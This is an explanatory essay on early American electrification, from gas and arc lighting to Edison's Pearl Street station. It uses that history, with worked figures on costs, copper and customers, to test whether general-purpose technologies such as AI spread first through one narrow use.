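# The electric light and AI adoption: why a general-purpose technology often spreads first through a narrow use

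## The claim and the terms it needs

Electrification is the shift of homes, workplaces and transport to electric power. In the United States, the sale of that power began in 1882, when Thomas Edison opened a generating station on Pearl Street in New York to supply current for lamps. *Electric Light and Power* (Gould, 1946) counts it as the first plant to produce and distribute electricity commercially. In 1902, the year of the first complete national census of the industry, lighting still brought in 84.6 per cent of power companies' earnings from electric service. Factories electrified their machinery later. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine) estimates that steam engines still provided about 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machines at the turn of the century. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors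 provided more than three-quarters of it.

People have inferred from this history that a technology with many possible uses may first reach the public through one of them, and that customers' payments for that use may fund equipment that other uses later share. Some now apply this idea to artificial intelligence (AI), expecting revenue from an early popular use to fund equipment that will eventually serve many others.

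Gas, like electricity, spread first through lighting. Many American towns had gasworks by the mid-nineteenth century, and according to IEEE's *Electric Light Teacher Background* (2018), a teaching text from the engineers' association, customers used gas almost exclusively for lighting until the late 1870s. Then they began using it for heating and cooking. This could mean that technologies with many uses tend to start with one, or only that people will pay well for light after dark.

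### One house, two uses

A dynamo turns mechanical motion into electric current. At Pearl Street, a steam engine supplied the motion. Wires carry the current to the customer, where a lamp turns it into light by heating a thin filament until it glows, or a motor turns it back into motion.

Take a house with eight lamps of 50 watts each and a washing machine with a 400-watt motor. A kilowatt is 1,000 watts. It is a rate of using energy, equal to about one and a third horsepower. With all eight lamps on, the house draws 0.4 kilowatts; with only the washing machine on, it also draws 0.4 kilowatts. A kilowatt-hour is the energy used at a rate of one kilowatt for one hour, so the energy is the rate multiplied by the time:

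- eight lamps for five hours: 0.4 kilowatts × 5 hours = 2 kilowatt-hours
- one wash lasting an hour: 0.4 kilowatts × 1 hour = 0.4 kilowatt-hours

The power company can bill the family for the kilowatt-hours it uses, but it has to build enough capacity to supply the most kilowatts the family draws at once. If the family does its washing in the evening with every lamp lit, the house draws 0.8 kilowatts and the company needs twice the generating capacity that the lamps alone require. If the family washes in the morning, the capacity already there for the lamps is enough. The company still pays for coal and for someone to mind the engine, but it doesn't have to buy another dynamo. This is what "sharing" equipment means in practice. Gould notes that central stations usually ran only in the evening, so the early industry had a great deal of idle equipment to share.

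Sharing equipment is not automatic, though. Gould points out that the current for a large factory usually travels at a much higher voltage (roughly, electrical pressure) than the current for a home, even though a kilowatt-hour looks like the same product in both cases. Whether wires and machines installed for lamps could also serve a factory or a streetcar line therefore depends on the particular equipment.

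### Central stations and isolated plants

The house in the example buys its current from a central station, a power plant that sells electricity to many customers over a shared network. The alternative was an isolated plant, a generator that a factory, hotel or office building owned for its own use. Gas lighting had already come from both kinds of plant.

Isolated plants were common. In *Central Electric Light and Power Stations 1907* (1910), the Bureau of the Census counted 3,620 central stations in the United States in 1902 and estimated that there were 50,000 isolated plants. It collected practically no statistics on what the isolated plants produced. Its estimate for 1907, 65,000, is even weaker because the Bureau assumed that isolated plants had multiplied at the same rate as central stations. But even a large error would leave many more isolated plants than central stations, and the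 Bureau noted that some isolated plants had a much larger capacity than many of the stations that sold to the public.

It was also unclear at the time which arrangement would win. Giberson's *The central station and the isolated plant* quotes a 1907 magazine article by H. S. Knowlton, who thought that industrial managers often found the choice "a most difficult problem". According to Knowlton, central-station men could not understand why sensible businessmen put up with scores of small, badly run installations that duplicated one another's capacity.

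The difference matters for the claim about light because only spending on central stations built a network that other customers could later join. When a hotel bought a dynamo to run its own lamps, it began using electric light but didn't extend wires to its neighbours.

### Four versions of the claim

Four versions of the claim "electricity started with light" need separate tests, because it is easy to give evidence for a modest version and then draw conclusions from a bolder one.

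- (a) Light came first. Lighting was electricity's first mass use, that is, the first application to reach a large number of paying or regular users.
- (b) Light paid for the network. Money from lighting customers, or the expectation of it, financed the central stations and their wires.
- (c) The network built for light made later uses possible. Streetcars, factory motors and household appliances ran on equipment that lighting had already justified, and would otherwise have come later, cost more or not come at all.
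- (d) AI will follow a similar order or timetable.

Dates and counts of users can settle (a), once we decide what counts as a mass use. Testing (b) requires financial records showing who invested, who paid, and for what. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) states a form of (b) in a footnote, crediting the economic historian Paul David with the point that demand from light bulbs led to centralised power stations.

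Version (c) is harder to show because it depends on what the owner of the motor would have done without the lighting company. Evidence that motors came after lamps is not enough to establish this.

An invented case shows how (a) can be true while (c) is false. A company begins selling current for lamps in a town in 1885. Ten years later, a streetcar company arrives, finds the lighting company's dynamos too small and its voltage unsuitable, and builds its own powerhouse. Lighting came first, so (a) is true. If lamp customers also paid for all of the lighting company's wires, (b) is true as well. But (c) is false because the streetcars use none of the equipment those customers paid for.

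Real streetcar companies often generated their own power. The Bureau of the Census found that electric railways produced 47.4 per cent of the combined output of railways and central stations in 1902. Some of this went to outside customers, with 251 railway companies taking in about $7.7 million by selling current for light, power and other purposes. If they charged roughly what central stations did on average (Gould's figures give 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour generated), those sales used about a tenth of what the railways produced, and most of the rest presumably moved streetcars.

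This does not rule out (c). The railways may have bought dynamos from manufacturers who had learned their trade on lighting orders, or hired engineers who had. In that case they would have relied on lighting for know-how rather than for a network. Anyone defending (c) in this looser sense should say so, because the evidence would come more from workshops and patents than from maps of wires.

Version (d) does not follow from the other three. It needs a further argument that AI resembles electricity in whatever respects produced the result. It also combines two predictions, and one could be right without the other. AI might spread through the same kinds of use in the same order but much faster, or it might take just as long while its uses arrive in a different order. Baily and colleagues warn that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies, but one can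 accept that view about timing without expecting AI to have a counterpart to the lamp.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call technologies like electricity general-purpose technologies. Industries of many kinds use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, gives these three properties in almost the same terms. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, software that produces text, images, computer code and other material in response to requests, has all three.

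They contrast the dynamo with the light bulb. Better lighting made work safer and more productive, and since nearly all work needs light, the gain was large. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed at its higher level, but lighting could not directly raise it further. The dynamo, with its wires and motors, led factory owners to rearrange their buildings and machines, which brought gains beyond those from simply replacing one source of power with another. On this view, the lamp was one application, and the general-purpose technology was the system behind it.

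The economic historian Alexander Field has objected to treating the dynamo as the general-purpose technology, arguing that it had been around for decades and that the steam turbine was the critical step towards commercial power. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that no single machine is the technology. They define electricity as the whole evolving body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current, and they treat the turbine as a separate, complementary technology. Their definition seems better here, since the question is how uses came to share a system.

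The three properties come in degrees. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared electrification with information technology and found that electrification was more pervasive, but information technology was well ahead in improvement and in prompting new inventions. Bekar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pervasive technology, those with many uses and those that are merely in wide use. Electricity does many different things, while a railway does one thing, moving people and goods, for almost every industry. They prefer a definition that covers both kinds, but the claim about light only makes sense for technologies with many uses, because it is about one use spreading before the others.

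Some economists instead define general-purpose technologies by their results. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in a later work also called *General Purpose Technologies*, say such a technology must be important enough to have a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues object that this definition assumes the economic effect that researchers want to investigate. Their example is the laser, which is used in shops, hospitals and observatories but fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. The definition poses a more immediate problem for AI, because nobody could call it general-purpose until it had affected the whole economy.

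The last of the six characteristics that Bekar and colleagues list is that general-purpose technologies typically begin in a crude form, "often with a narrow range of uses". This may well be accurate, but including it in the definition would make the claim about narrow beginnings partly true by definition, and electricity could then hardly count as evidence for it. The three-property definition avoids this problem because it doesn't specify how a technology starts.

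Hindsight causes a related problem. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no agreed moment of change in between. They also mention hydrogen fuel cells, which have much of the potential but have never become efficient enough to spread. A list of general-purpose technologies leaves out cases like that. So even if every technology on the list began narrowly, it would not follow that a technology with a narrow start today is likely to broaden. (The path need not run from one use outwards, either: in Bresnahan's models, separate industries can each solve their own problem first, and someone later extracts a general technology from the solutions.)

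### Three meanings of "narrow"

A first use can be narrow because the technology serves few purposes, has few users, or gets most of its revenue from one purpose. These conditions often occur together, but electric lighting was a single purpose with an enormous number of potential users.

Radio began with a narrow purpose and few kinds of users. Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that Guglielmo Marconi expected it to carry private messages between two points that wires could not connect, and expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies. He did not plan to broadcast to the public. Computers had a similar start. In 1949 people thought of them as tools for rapid calculation in a few scientific and data-processing settings, and Thomas Watson senior, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market.

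Rosenberg judges Watson less harshly than most people who tell this story. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and the market for machines like that really was small. Watson's mistake was failing to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. If Rosenberg is right that new technologies usually start out this primitive, a narrow start may reflect what the early equipment can do at a tolerable price and have little to do with customers' tastes.

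Measuring by revenue can give yet another result. Gould's figures for 1917 show that American central stations got 60.6 per cent of their income from electric service from lighting, but lighting made up only about a quarter of the kilowatt-hours they sold. Most of the energy went to driving machines. Lighting's share of income was larger because current for lighting sold for an average of 5.54 cents per kilowatt-hour, while current for power, mostly industrial, sold for 1.22 cents. At those averages, the house with eight lamps would have paid about 11 cents for its evening's 2 kilowatt-hours, and a factory less than 2.5 cents for the same energy.

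## Telegraph, electroplating and arc lights before 1880

The telegraph became a mass use of electricity before lighting did. In 1878, when inventors were still demonstrating electric lamps in public, Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, carried almost 24 million messages. It had 206,202 miles of wire and about 8,000 offices, according to official statistics reprinted in Hopkins and Bond's *Scientific American Reference Book*. Its average charge had fallen from $1.05 in 1868 to 39 cents. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Number of Messages Sent, Western Union Telegraph Company for United States* lists 9.2 million messages for 1870 and 29.2 million for 1880.

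That was well under one message a year for each of the country's roughly 50 million people, and the totals don't show how many people sent the messages. A grain broker might have sent dozens a week. But a service with thousands of offices and millions of paid messages is a mass use on any reasonable reading, so version (a) of the claim needs amending. The obvious amendment is that lighting was the first mass use of electricity as a source of power. Whether this merely rescues the claim by redefining it depends on what the telegraph used its current for.

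### Electricity as a signal

A telegraph operator pressed a key to close a circuit, which sent current along the line to an electromagnet at the receiving station. The electromagnet pulled on a small iron arm, and long and short pulls spelled out the message. In this device, called a relay, the arm usually only had to switch on a second circuit, whose local battery powered the instrument the receiving clerk listened to. The current on the line could therefore be very weak.

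The telegraph's electricity came from batteries, which needed a lot of upkeep. Pope's *Modern Practice of the Electric Telegraph* describes the Grove battery, for many years the only kind used on American lines. Each cell held zinc in dilute sulphuric acid and a strip of platinum in nitric acid. Staff had to take the battery apart every night and empty out the nitric acid, then brush the zincs and add fresh acid in the morning. The zincs lasted about three months. A battery with carbon in place of platinum cost less than a third as much to run, but someone still had to replace a third of one of its solutions every morning.

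Companies could put up with this because the batteries had so little to do. Take a line 300 miles long with 15 stations. The usual iron wire had a resistance of about 20 ohms a mile, or 6,000 ohms in all, and engineers chose relays whose combined resistance was about the same. Eighty Grove cells, at 1.9 volts each, gave 152 volts. Current in amperes is voltage divided by resistance, and power in watts is voltage multiplied by current:

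- current: 152 volts ÷ 12,000 ohms = about 0.013 amperes
- power: 152 volts × 0.013 amperes = about 2 watts

So the whole line, with all its stations, ran on about a twenty-fifth of the power of one 50-watt lamp.

Telegraph wire could not have carried useful power. The power a wire wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. An early electric streetlamp took about 10 amperes and used 450 watts. Sending 10 amperes through a single mile of telegraph wire, with a resistance of 20 ohms, would have wasted 10 × 10 × 20, or 2,000 watts, more than four times what the lamp needed. Supplying power required different wires that ran to customers' buildings, whereas most people who sent telegrams handed them in at an office.

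The amendment to (a) therefore seems fair. Telegraph companies sold messages, and their customers did not get an electricity supply that could later run a lamp or motor too.

The telegraph industry also provided electric lighting with skilled workers and experienced managers. Platt (1991), in *The Electric City*, a history of electrification in Chicago, describes a large community of telegraph operators and technicians who had their own unions and clubs and helped install the city's first electric lights. Anson Stager, one of its members, began by stringing telegraph lines in New York State and coordinated military telegraphs during the Civil War. He later headed both Western Union's western operations and the Western Electric Manufacturing Company, which made Western Union's equipment. Investors had also seen electrical businesses operate on a large scale. Western Union had a capital stock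 of $41 million and made a profit of $2.8 million in 1869, as Scientific American reported in *Annual Report of the President of the Western Union Telegraph Company*.

In Cleveland the connection was more direct. Charles Brush, who had studied mining engineering and was then selling iron ore, told a boyhood friend who managed the Telegraph Supply Company about his plans for electric lighting. The company gave him materials and a place to work, and in 1880, after his lamps began to sell, it became the Brush Electric Company, as La Favre recounts in *Charles Brush and the Arc Light*. Malone, in *Telegraphs to Incandescent Lamps*, treats the whole American electrical industry as a sequence in which each new product built on the knowledge and firms that the last one produced.

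This is awkward for version (c), that lighting made later uses possible. If lighting deserves credit for streetcars because streetcar builders learned from lighting engineers, then the telegraph deserves credit for lighting by the same reasoning.

### Electroplating

Electroplating used electric current to coat cheap metal with silver or gold. A plater would hang a fork, for example, in a solution containing silver and pass current through the liquid, which deposited silver on the fork. In 1840, the Elkington firm in Birmingham, England, patented a process that used a cyanide solution, according to LAPADA's *Object Literature*.

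Platers at first used batteries, as telegraph companies did, but some soon changed to generators. John Stephen Woolrich, a Birmingham chemist, patented the use of a generator for plating in 1842. The next year he wrote that for about £15 he could build a machine that would deposit 60 ounces of silver a week. A machine of his design was built for Elkington's in 1844, 38 years before Pearl Street. It is thought to be the earliest generator in industrial use, according to *John Stephen Woolrich* in Grace's Guide.

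By his figures, depositing 60 troy ounces (nearly 1.9 kilograms) of silver in a 60-hour week took about 8 amperes, since one ampere deposits about 4 grams an hour. That is hundreds of times the current on the telegraph line, but a plating bath needs only a volt or two. At 8 amperes, 66 feet of telegraph wire would have used up all of a 2-volt supply, leaving none for the bath. Thicker wire would have helped, but it was much simpler to put the generator next to the bath.

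An American plating dynamo of about 1876, which The Henry Ford lists as *Electroplating Dynamo, Used by the Hanson Van Winkle Munning Company, circa 1876*, measures only 12 by 18 by 10 inches. A plating works with one of these was an isolated plant, generating electricity for its own use. Many people may have eaten with its silver-plated forks, but they were buying silver plate and had no connection to the dynamo. Electroplating therefore gave manufacturers an early reason to build generators, but no one needed a network for it.

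### The arc lamp

Electric light was older than the telegraph and electroplating businesses. Humphry Davy, an English chemist, showed it to the Royal Society in about 1809 using a battery of 2,000 cells. Schroeder (1923), in *History of Electric Light*, cites an estimate that the current cost six dollars a minute. In 1848 an inventor named Archereau exhibited two battery-powered lamps in Paris, but they worked unreliably and after a few weeks proved much too expensive to run. Battery power was affordable for a 2-watt telegraph line but not for a lamp that needed hundreds of watts. Commercial use began only with dynamos, first at an English lighthouse in 1862.

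Davy's light was an arc. An arc lamp has two carbon rods that touch at first so that current can pass between them. An electromagnet then pulls them slightly apart. The current keeps flowing across the gap through hot gas and heats the tips until they shine brilliantly. Both rods burn away in the open air, so the gap widens and the voltage across it rises. In the better lamps, the higher voltage strengthened a second electromagnet, which worked against the first and let the rods move closer together again.

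Brush's lamp regulated itself in this way. It also carried two pairs of rods, each lasting about eight hours, and switched from one pair to the other so that it could burn all night.

Brush connected his lamps in series, so the same current went through every lamp in turn and then back to the dynamo. Each lamp took about 10 amperes at 45 volts. The twelve he lit around a Cleveland park in April 1879 therefore needed only 10 amperes, but they needed 12 × 45, or 540 volts, plus the voltage lost in the wires. The low current allowed the loop of wire to be long and fairly thin.

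A break anywhere in the loop would have put out every lamp. Brush dealt with failures by adding a device that let current bypass a dead lamp, as the online history *Brush Arc Lamps* explains. But Schroeder says that in 1878 there was no means of turning one lamp in a series system on or off without doing the same to all the others. This hardly mattered in a street, where every lamp came on at dusk. It would have been intolerable in a house. (A later solution, in an 1895 schoolbook quoted in the University of South Florida's *Arc Lamps In Series*, was to short-circuit the lamp, giving the current an easier path around it.)

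The light was also far too strong for a room. Manufacturers sold the standard lamp as 2,000 candlepower, but Schroeder notes that it reached this only in one direction under the best conditions and averaged 575. Even the average equals about 40 gas flames burning at a single point. When the Academy of Music in Chicago first used electric light on stage, the actors walked out after the first act because the light made their make-up look unreal.

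### Chicago's two lamps

On 25 April 1878, John Barrett, who ran Chicago's fire-alarm telegraph, tested two Brush lamps at the city's Water Tower. They flickered a lot, but the crowd was impressed, and the two lamps reportedly gave more light than 650 gas streetlamps. The next night, in front of a larger crowd, the lamps glowed briefly and went out. Barrett got them working over the following two weeks, and people nine miles away claimed to have seen them.

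The figure of 650 is too high. Platt puts the arc lamp at almost 2,000 candlepower and a gas lamp at 12 to 16, so two arc lamps equal 250 to 330 gas lamps. At Schroeder's average of 575 candlepower per arc lamp, they equal about 70 to 100.

An arc lamp floods the area around its post with light but leaves side streets dark, which limited how many gas lamps it could replace. In New York, each arc lamp replaced 22.7 gas lamps in 1881 but only 4.6 by 1885, as the city moved to closer coverage, according to Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*. For the areas concerned, arc lighting cost the city 17 per cent less than gas in 1881 but more than three times as much in 1885. New York paid anyway, as did most other American cities that tried arc lighting. They seem to have cared more about brighter streets than about saving money.

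The Brush company often started a local firm in a city, offered to light some streets for less than the gas company charged (or free for a limited demonstration), and later raised the price. By the end of 1881, its lamps lit streets in New York, Boston, Philadelphia, San Francisco and several other cities.

In Chicago, hotels and shops were the early users of arc lights. John Drake, a hotel owner, had arc lamps in his lobby by January 1880, and a rival soon installed twenty for guests attending the Republican national convention. In June 1881, P. S. Kingsland put a dynamo in the basement of the YMCA and began renting fifty lamps to neighbouring stores at $1.50 a night each. One electrician recalled that Kingsland's firm bought one make of machine after another, using each "until the sheriff took it away". When two other small operators competed on State Street a couple of years later, the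 price fell to 50 cents. By 1885 the city had more than a thousand arc lamps, nearly all of them downtown.

These businesses sold electric light before Pearl Street opened, so Gould's description of Edison's station as the first to distribute electricity commercially needs some qualification. Brush lamps were lighting parts of Broadway in 1880, and large central stations for arc lamps were running in New York by 1881. Kingsland's customers, however, paid for a lamp for the night rather than for current to use as they liked, and they could not have plugged anything else into a series circuit designed for arc lamps.

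Arc lighting may not have been a mass use by 1880, when Shiman counts 2,264 Brush lamps in the United States. Streetlamps are hard to classify because one customer, the city, pays for a lamp that perhaps thousands of people walk under. By 1890, when the country had 235,000 arc lamps, arc lighting was clearly a mass use.

### Gas had already found the customers

Investors in electric light already knew that people would pay for light from a central plant, because gas companies had been selling it for decades. These companies made gas from coal, stored it in tanks and piped it under the streets to burners on customers' walls and ceilings.

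Chicago's first gas company began service in September 1850. Before producing any gas, it had obtained a ten-year monopoly on laying pipes, a city contract for streetlamps, and orders from 125 shopkeepers, which greatly reduced the risk of investing so much in underground pipes. By 1860 it had 2,000 customers, and its mains had grown from 5 miles to 53. It charged households at least $3 per thousand cubic feet for more than 25 years. An ordinary burner used about 5 cubic feet an hour, so one flame cost at least 1.5 cents an hour. Improved lighting at home remained a privilege of the middle classes and the rich.

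Gas companies made large profits at these prices. Platt estimates that at least 70 per cent of the price in Chicago went to stockholders by the early 1880s. Shiman cites a New York Senate committee, which found that the seven major gas companies in New York City took in $2.17 per thousand cubic feet in 1883 and kept 99 cents, or about 46 per cent, as profit.

Customers had complaints besides the price. The flames heated the room, flickered, and left soot on walls and furniture, and a burner left open could suffocate people or cause an explosion. But gas burners suited homes in ways that arc lamps did not. A customer could light a single burner by turning a tap and striking a match, without affecting anyone else's, and its 12 to 16 candlepower was about right for most household purposes.

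This is probably why arc lamps did gas companies less damage than investors feared. By 1885, New York's gas companies had lost only about a tenth of the street-lighting business to Brush. Some reports credited electric light with raising gas sales, because people used to brighter streets burned more gas indoors. Gas shares did plunge in 1878, but investors were reacting to Edison's announcement of a small electric lamp for indoor use. He had concluded that a household system would have to work like gas, and he closely studied how gas companies distributed it.

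## A supply system designed for the lamp, 1878–1890

Edison wrote in a notebook that he aimed to "effect exact imitation of all done by gas", according to *Forty Years of Edison Service* (Martin, 1922), a history published by New York's power company. He therefore had to match the price of gas lighting as well as the kind of light it gave.

Francis Upton, his mathematician, worked out the money in September 1880, in a *Notebook Entry* in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, an edition of the inventor's documents. Upton assumed that each lamp would replace a gas jet burning 5 cubic feet an hour. He priced the gas at $1.50 per thousand cubic feet, about a third less than New York's gas companies were taking in three years later. A lamp-hour (one lamp burning for one hour) was then worth three-quarters of a cent. For 10,000 lamps lasting 600 hours each, he got:

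- income at the price of gas: $45,000
- cost of power: $15,000
- cost of lamps, at 35 cents each: $3,500
- profit: $26,500

This calculation assumed eight lamps per horsepower. A ninth lamp per horsepower would have added about $5,200 to the profit on the same assumptions. Upton calculated $6,917, using an income figure that his editors could not explain. He also argued that a 12-candlepower lamp would satisfy customers as well as a gas jet rated at 16 candlepower, because gas burners in ordinary use fell short of their rating. The company could run ten of the weaker lamps per horsepower.

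The estimate includes nothing for wires under the street, which turned out to be the most expensive part of the system.

### The copper problem

Edison wanted customers to be able to switch each lamp separately, as they could a gas burner, so he connected the lamps in parallel, each bridging two wires like a rung of a ladder. Every lamp gets the full voltage and draws its own current. The currents add up, unlike in Brush's series circuits, so if one lamp takes 0.75 amperes, a thousand take 750.

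Suppose the lamps use a total power P at a voltage V, and the wires to them and back have a resistance R. Then:

- current in the wires = P/V
- power lost as heat in the wires = (P/V)² × R
- lost power as a share of the power used = PR/V²

Doubling the voltage cuts the share of power lost in the wires to a quarter. Alternatively, the company can keep the same loss and use less copper. A wire's resistance is inversely proportional to its cross-section, so at a fixed loss the cross-section needed falls with the square of the voltage.

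A circuit supplying 100 lamps of 75 watts each, 500 feet from the dynamo, needs 1,000 feet of wire. With a 10 per cent loss at 100 volts, the wire can have a resistance of 0.13 ohms, which takes about 240 pounds of copper. At 25 cents a pound, the copper costs 60 cents per lamp. At 10 volts, the same lamps need a hundred times as much copper, which costs $60 per lamp. At Upton's price, a lamp would have to burn for 8,000 hours to bring in $60, and he expected it to last 600 hours.

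The voltage determines how much resistance a lamp needs. A lamp of resistance r uses V²/r watts, so a 75-watt lamp needs a resistance of 1.3 ohms at 10 volts and 133 ohms at 100 volts. For n identical lamps, the lost share PR/V² simplifies to nR/r. If the lamps have ten times the resistance, the wires can too with the same share lost, so they need only a tenth of the copper.

Edison decided that his lamps needed high resistance before he had a durable lamp that provided it. In the Association of Edison Illuminating Companies' *Edisonia* (1904), Charles Clarke, who became chief engineer of Edison's company, traces this sequence through patents. A British patent of December 1878 and an American application of February 1879 already specified high-resistance lamps in parallel, so that the supply wires would not be too large and costly. Edison first tried platinum wire. In October 1879 he found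 that a carbonised cotton thread, sealed in a glass bulb with almost all the air removed, had the resistance he wanted and was surprisingly durable.

Edison could not keep raising the voltage, because a higher voltage required a filament with more resistance, which had to be longer or thinner. He told Martin that he chose 110 volts by weighing the cost of copper against the difficulty of making filaments that were stable at high voltages.

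Even at 110 volts, customers had to be close to the station. A wire twice as long needs twice the cross-section to keep the same resistance, and so uses four times the copper.

### Feeders, a third wire and a better dynamo

The formula for total loss does not account for another difficulty: a lamp's brightness depends on its voltage, and voltage falls along a wire that carries current. When Edison tested his system at his laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1880–81, lamps near the dynamo got 110 volts and those at the far end got 95. The obvious layout was a "tree", in which thick wires left the station and branched into thinner ones, with customers connected all along them. Keeping the first and last lamps on a tree at nearly the same voltage required a great deal of copper throughout.

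In August 1880, Edison applied for a patent on his solution, which used two kinds of wire. Feeders, which had no lamps connected to them, ran from the station to points in the district, and mains ran from those points past the customers' buildings. A large voltage drop along a feeder was acceptable because the station could raise its own voltage to make up for it. Pearl Street's dynamos could produce 115 to 120 volts for lamps designed for 103. The drop had to be small only along the mains, which were short.

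Harper Brothers' *Thomas Alva Edison In Menlo Park, NJ* (1929), an admiring biography, describes a comparison of two wiring systems for an imaginary district of 36 city blocks, with 16 customers on each block and 15 lamps per customer. The tree system needed 803,250 pounds of copper, costing $23.24 per lamp. Feeders and mains needed 128,739 pounds, costing $3.72 per lamp, a saving of 84 per cent. The models used to show this were exhibits in a patent case, so their makers had a reason to choose a layout that favoured the feeder system. But even a much smaller saving would have mattered when a lamp earned less than a cent an hour.

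In 1883 Edison patented the three-wire system, which further reduced the copper needed. Two dynamos in series put 220 volts across a pair of outer wires, and a third wire between them let each lamp still receive 110. When the lamps on the two sides drew equal current, the middle wire carried none. By the rule above, doubling the voltage means each outer wire needs only a quarter of its former cross-section. With a middle wire of the same size, the three wires together use three-eighths of the copper in the original two, a saving of 62.5 per cent, which is the figure Martin gives. Pearl Street opened too early to use the system and began with two wires.

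Edison also had to depart from usual practice with dynamos. Electricians commonly held that a dynamo's internal resistance should equal that of the circuit it supplied. This draws the most power from a given machine, but half of the power generated is lost inside the machine, and Edison wanted to sell that half. If the internal resistance is only a ninth of the circuit's, 90 per cent of the power reaches the circuit.

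The large dynamos for Pearl Street were nicknamed Jumbos after a circus elephant. Each had an armature (the rotating part that generates the current) with a resistance of 0.0039 ohms, so at full output, about 850 amperes and 100 kilowatts, the armature lost less than 3 kilowatts as heat.

### The canvass of 1880

Edison chose where to build by finding out how much light people were already buying. The Harper Brothers biography says he sent men through lower Manhattan on various days to count the gas jets burning at each hour, until two or three in the morning. Canvassers then went from house to house, recording how many jets each building had, how long they burned on average and what the light cost. They also listed everyone who used mechanical power, how much they used, and every hoistway that could take an electric motor.

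The district had about 18,000 gas jets, 90 elevators and 80 sewing machines, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers. Edison later remembered 554 hoists. In the same recollection, quoted in the National Park Service's *Beehives of Invention*, he described buildings where a horse was taken upstairs to work the hoist and stayed there until it died. He may have counted hoists worked by animals or by hand as well as elevators with engines.

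Edison had first intended to serve everything from Canal Street down to Wall Street, but decided this was too much for a first attempt. The final district covered about a sixth of a square mile by Martin's reckoning. (Several accounts say nearly a square mile, which is much too large for the streets they name as its boundaries.) It contained banks, brokerages, newspapers and the banking firm Drexel, Morgan & Company, whose partners were among the investors. Edison wanted financiers to see the demonstration. Pearl Street was a rather favourable test of the demand for electric light, since few other places had so many prosperous offices so close together.

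Edison had not researched land prices. He looked for a run-down street near the water and expected to pay about $10,000 for each of two buildings, but the owners wanted $75,000 and $80,000. He had planned on a plot 200 feet square. Because the site he got was smaller, he had to put the dynamos on an upper floor, above the boilers.

### Pearl Street's costs and customers

Edison's companies sold isolated plants, the first for the steamship *Columbia* in 1880, and opened a demonstration station in London in April 1882. The Pearl Street station began service on 4 September 1882 with one dynamo and about 400 lamps. When the staff connected a second dynamo, the two engines alternately raced and almost stopped, and the station ran on one machine for some time.

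The New York company paid about $300,000 for the properties, the station and the wires. Interest, administration, canvassing and patent fees brought the total to more than half a million dollars. Investors supplied that money long before any lamp customer paid a bill.

A circular offered to connect buildings on trial. Customers would pay for their wiring if they kept the light and owe nothing if they gave it up. The company did not charge for current until early 1883. The Harper Brothers biography presents the delay as prudent, since early breakdowns might have made paying customers lose confidence. In Edison's less flattering account to Martin, the company was "not very commercial" and kept its books badly.

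Edison needed a meter to charge for current. His meter passed a small, fixed fraction of the customer's current through a solution between two zinc plates, moving zinc from one plate to the other. Staff weighed the plates periodically to work out the bill. Unlike the nightly charge for an arc lamp in Chicago, a metered charge could apply to current used for any purpose. The first bill, for $50.40, went to a brass and copper company, which paid on 18 January 1883.

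Sources disagree about how many customers there were, especially at the start.

| Date | Customers | Lamps connected or in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 1882 | 85 | about 400 | Sulzberger |
| 1 October 1882 | 59 | 1,284 | Martin (customers); Association of Edison Illuminating Companies (lamps) |
| 1 December 1882 | 203 | 3,144 | Martin |
| 1 January 1883 | 231 | 3,477 | Association of Edison Illuminating Companies |
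| 1 September 1883 | 455 | 8,218 | Martin |
| 1 December 1883 | 513 | 10,297 | Association of Edison Illuminating Companies |

Sulzberger's *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station* gives 85 customers on opening day, and other accounts give 82. Neither figure fits with the count of 59 a month later. They may include people whose premises were wired but had no current yet. The *New York Times* reported that only a third of the district was lit on the first night, and that the fire insurers had a single expert to inspect all the wiring. For the end of 1882, the Harper Brothers biography gives more than 240 customers, against 231 in the table. The station grew fast by any of these counts, and within a year the number of lamps it powered was nearly half the number of gas jets the canvassers had found.

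Profit came more slowly. Clarke's *Report* of 14 November 1882 put spending so far at $396,000 and the eventual total at $557,000. It estimated the cost of light at about 1.3 cents per lamp-hour. Upton's figures had implied 0.3 cents, but he had counted only power and lamps, and Clarke presumably included much more. At New York's 1883 gas price of $2.17 per thousand cubic feet, an hour of gaslight from one jet cost about 1.1 cents. If Clarke was right, the company could not yet match the price of gas without losing money.

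The station lost money in its first year, though only $4,457.50. In 1884 it made $35,554.49, about 6 per cent of the $600,000 at which Edison valued it. Longer-lasting lamps probably helped, because the company had to replace them less often. Their average life rose from 400 hours in January 1884 to 914 in November.

The lamps were off most of the time. Bills for November 1883 came to $9,102.45, or about 88 cents per lamp. If the price was around a cent per lamp-hour, the average lamp burned about three hours a day.

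### What a cent bought

In 1887 the Edison company in Chicago charged 1 cent per lamp-hour. New York's price seems to have been about the same two years later. Marks's *Report* to the Edison Electric Light Co of Philadelphia (1889) put it at the equivalent of gas at $2 per thousand cubic feet, or 1 cent for 5 cubic feet. Companies were still quoting the price of electric light in terms of the gas it replaced.

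The price per kilowatt-hour depended on the lamp. Pearl Street's early lamps used 72 to 82 watts. By about 1890 the New York company was getting 15 lamps to the horsepower, or about 50 watts each, according to a letter in *A Selective Microfilm Edition* of Edison's papers. Thus 1 cent per lamp-hour was:

- about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour with a 75-watt lamp
- 20 cents per kilowatt-hour with a 50-watt lamp

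A company that kept its price per lamp-hour the same while lamps improved could therefore earn 50% more from each unit of energy. Customers were no worse off, because they were paying for light and got as much as before.

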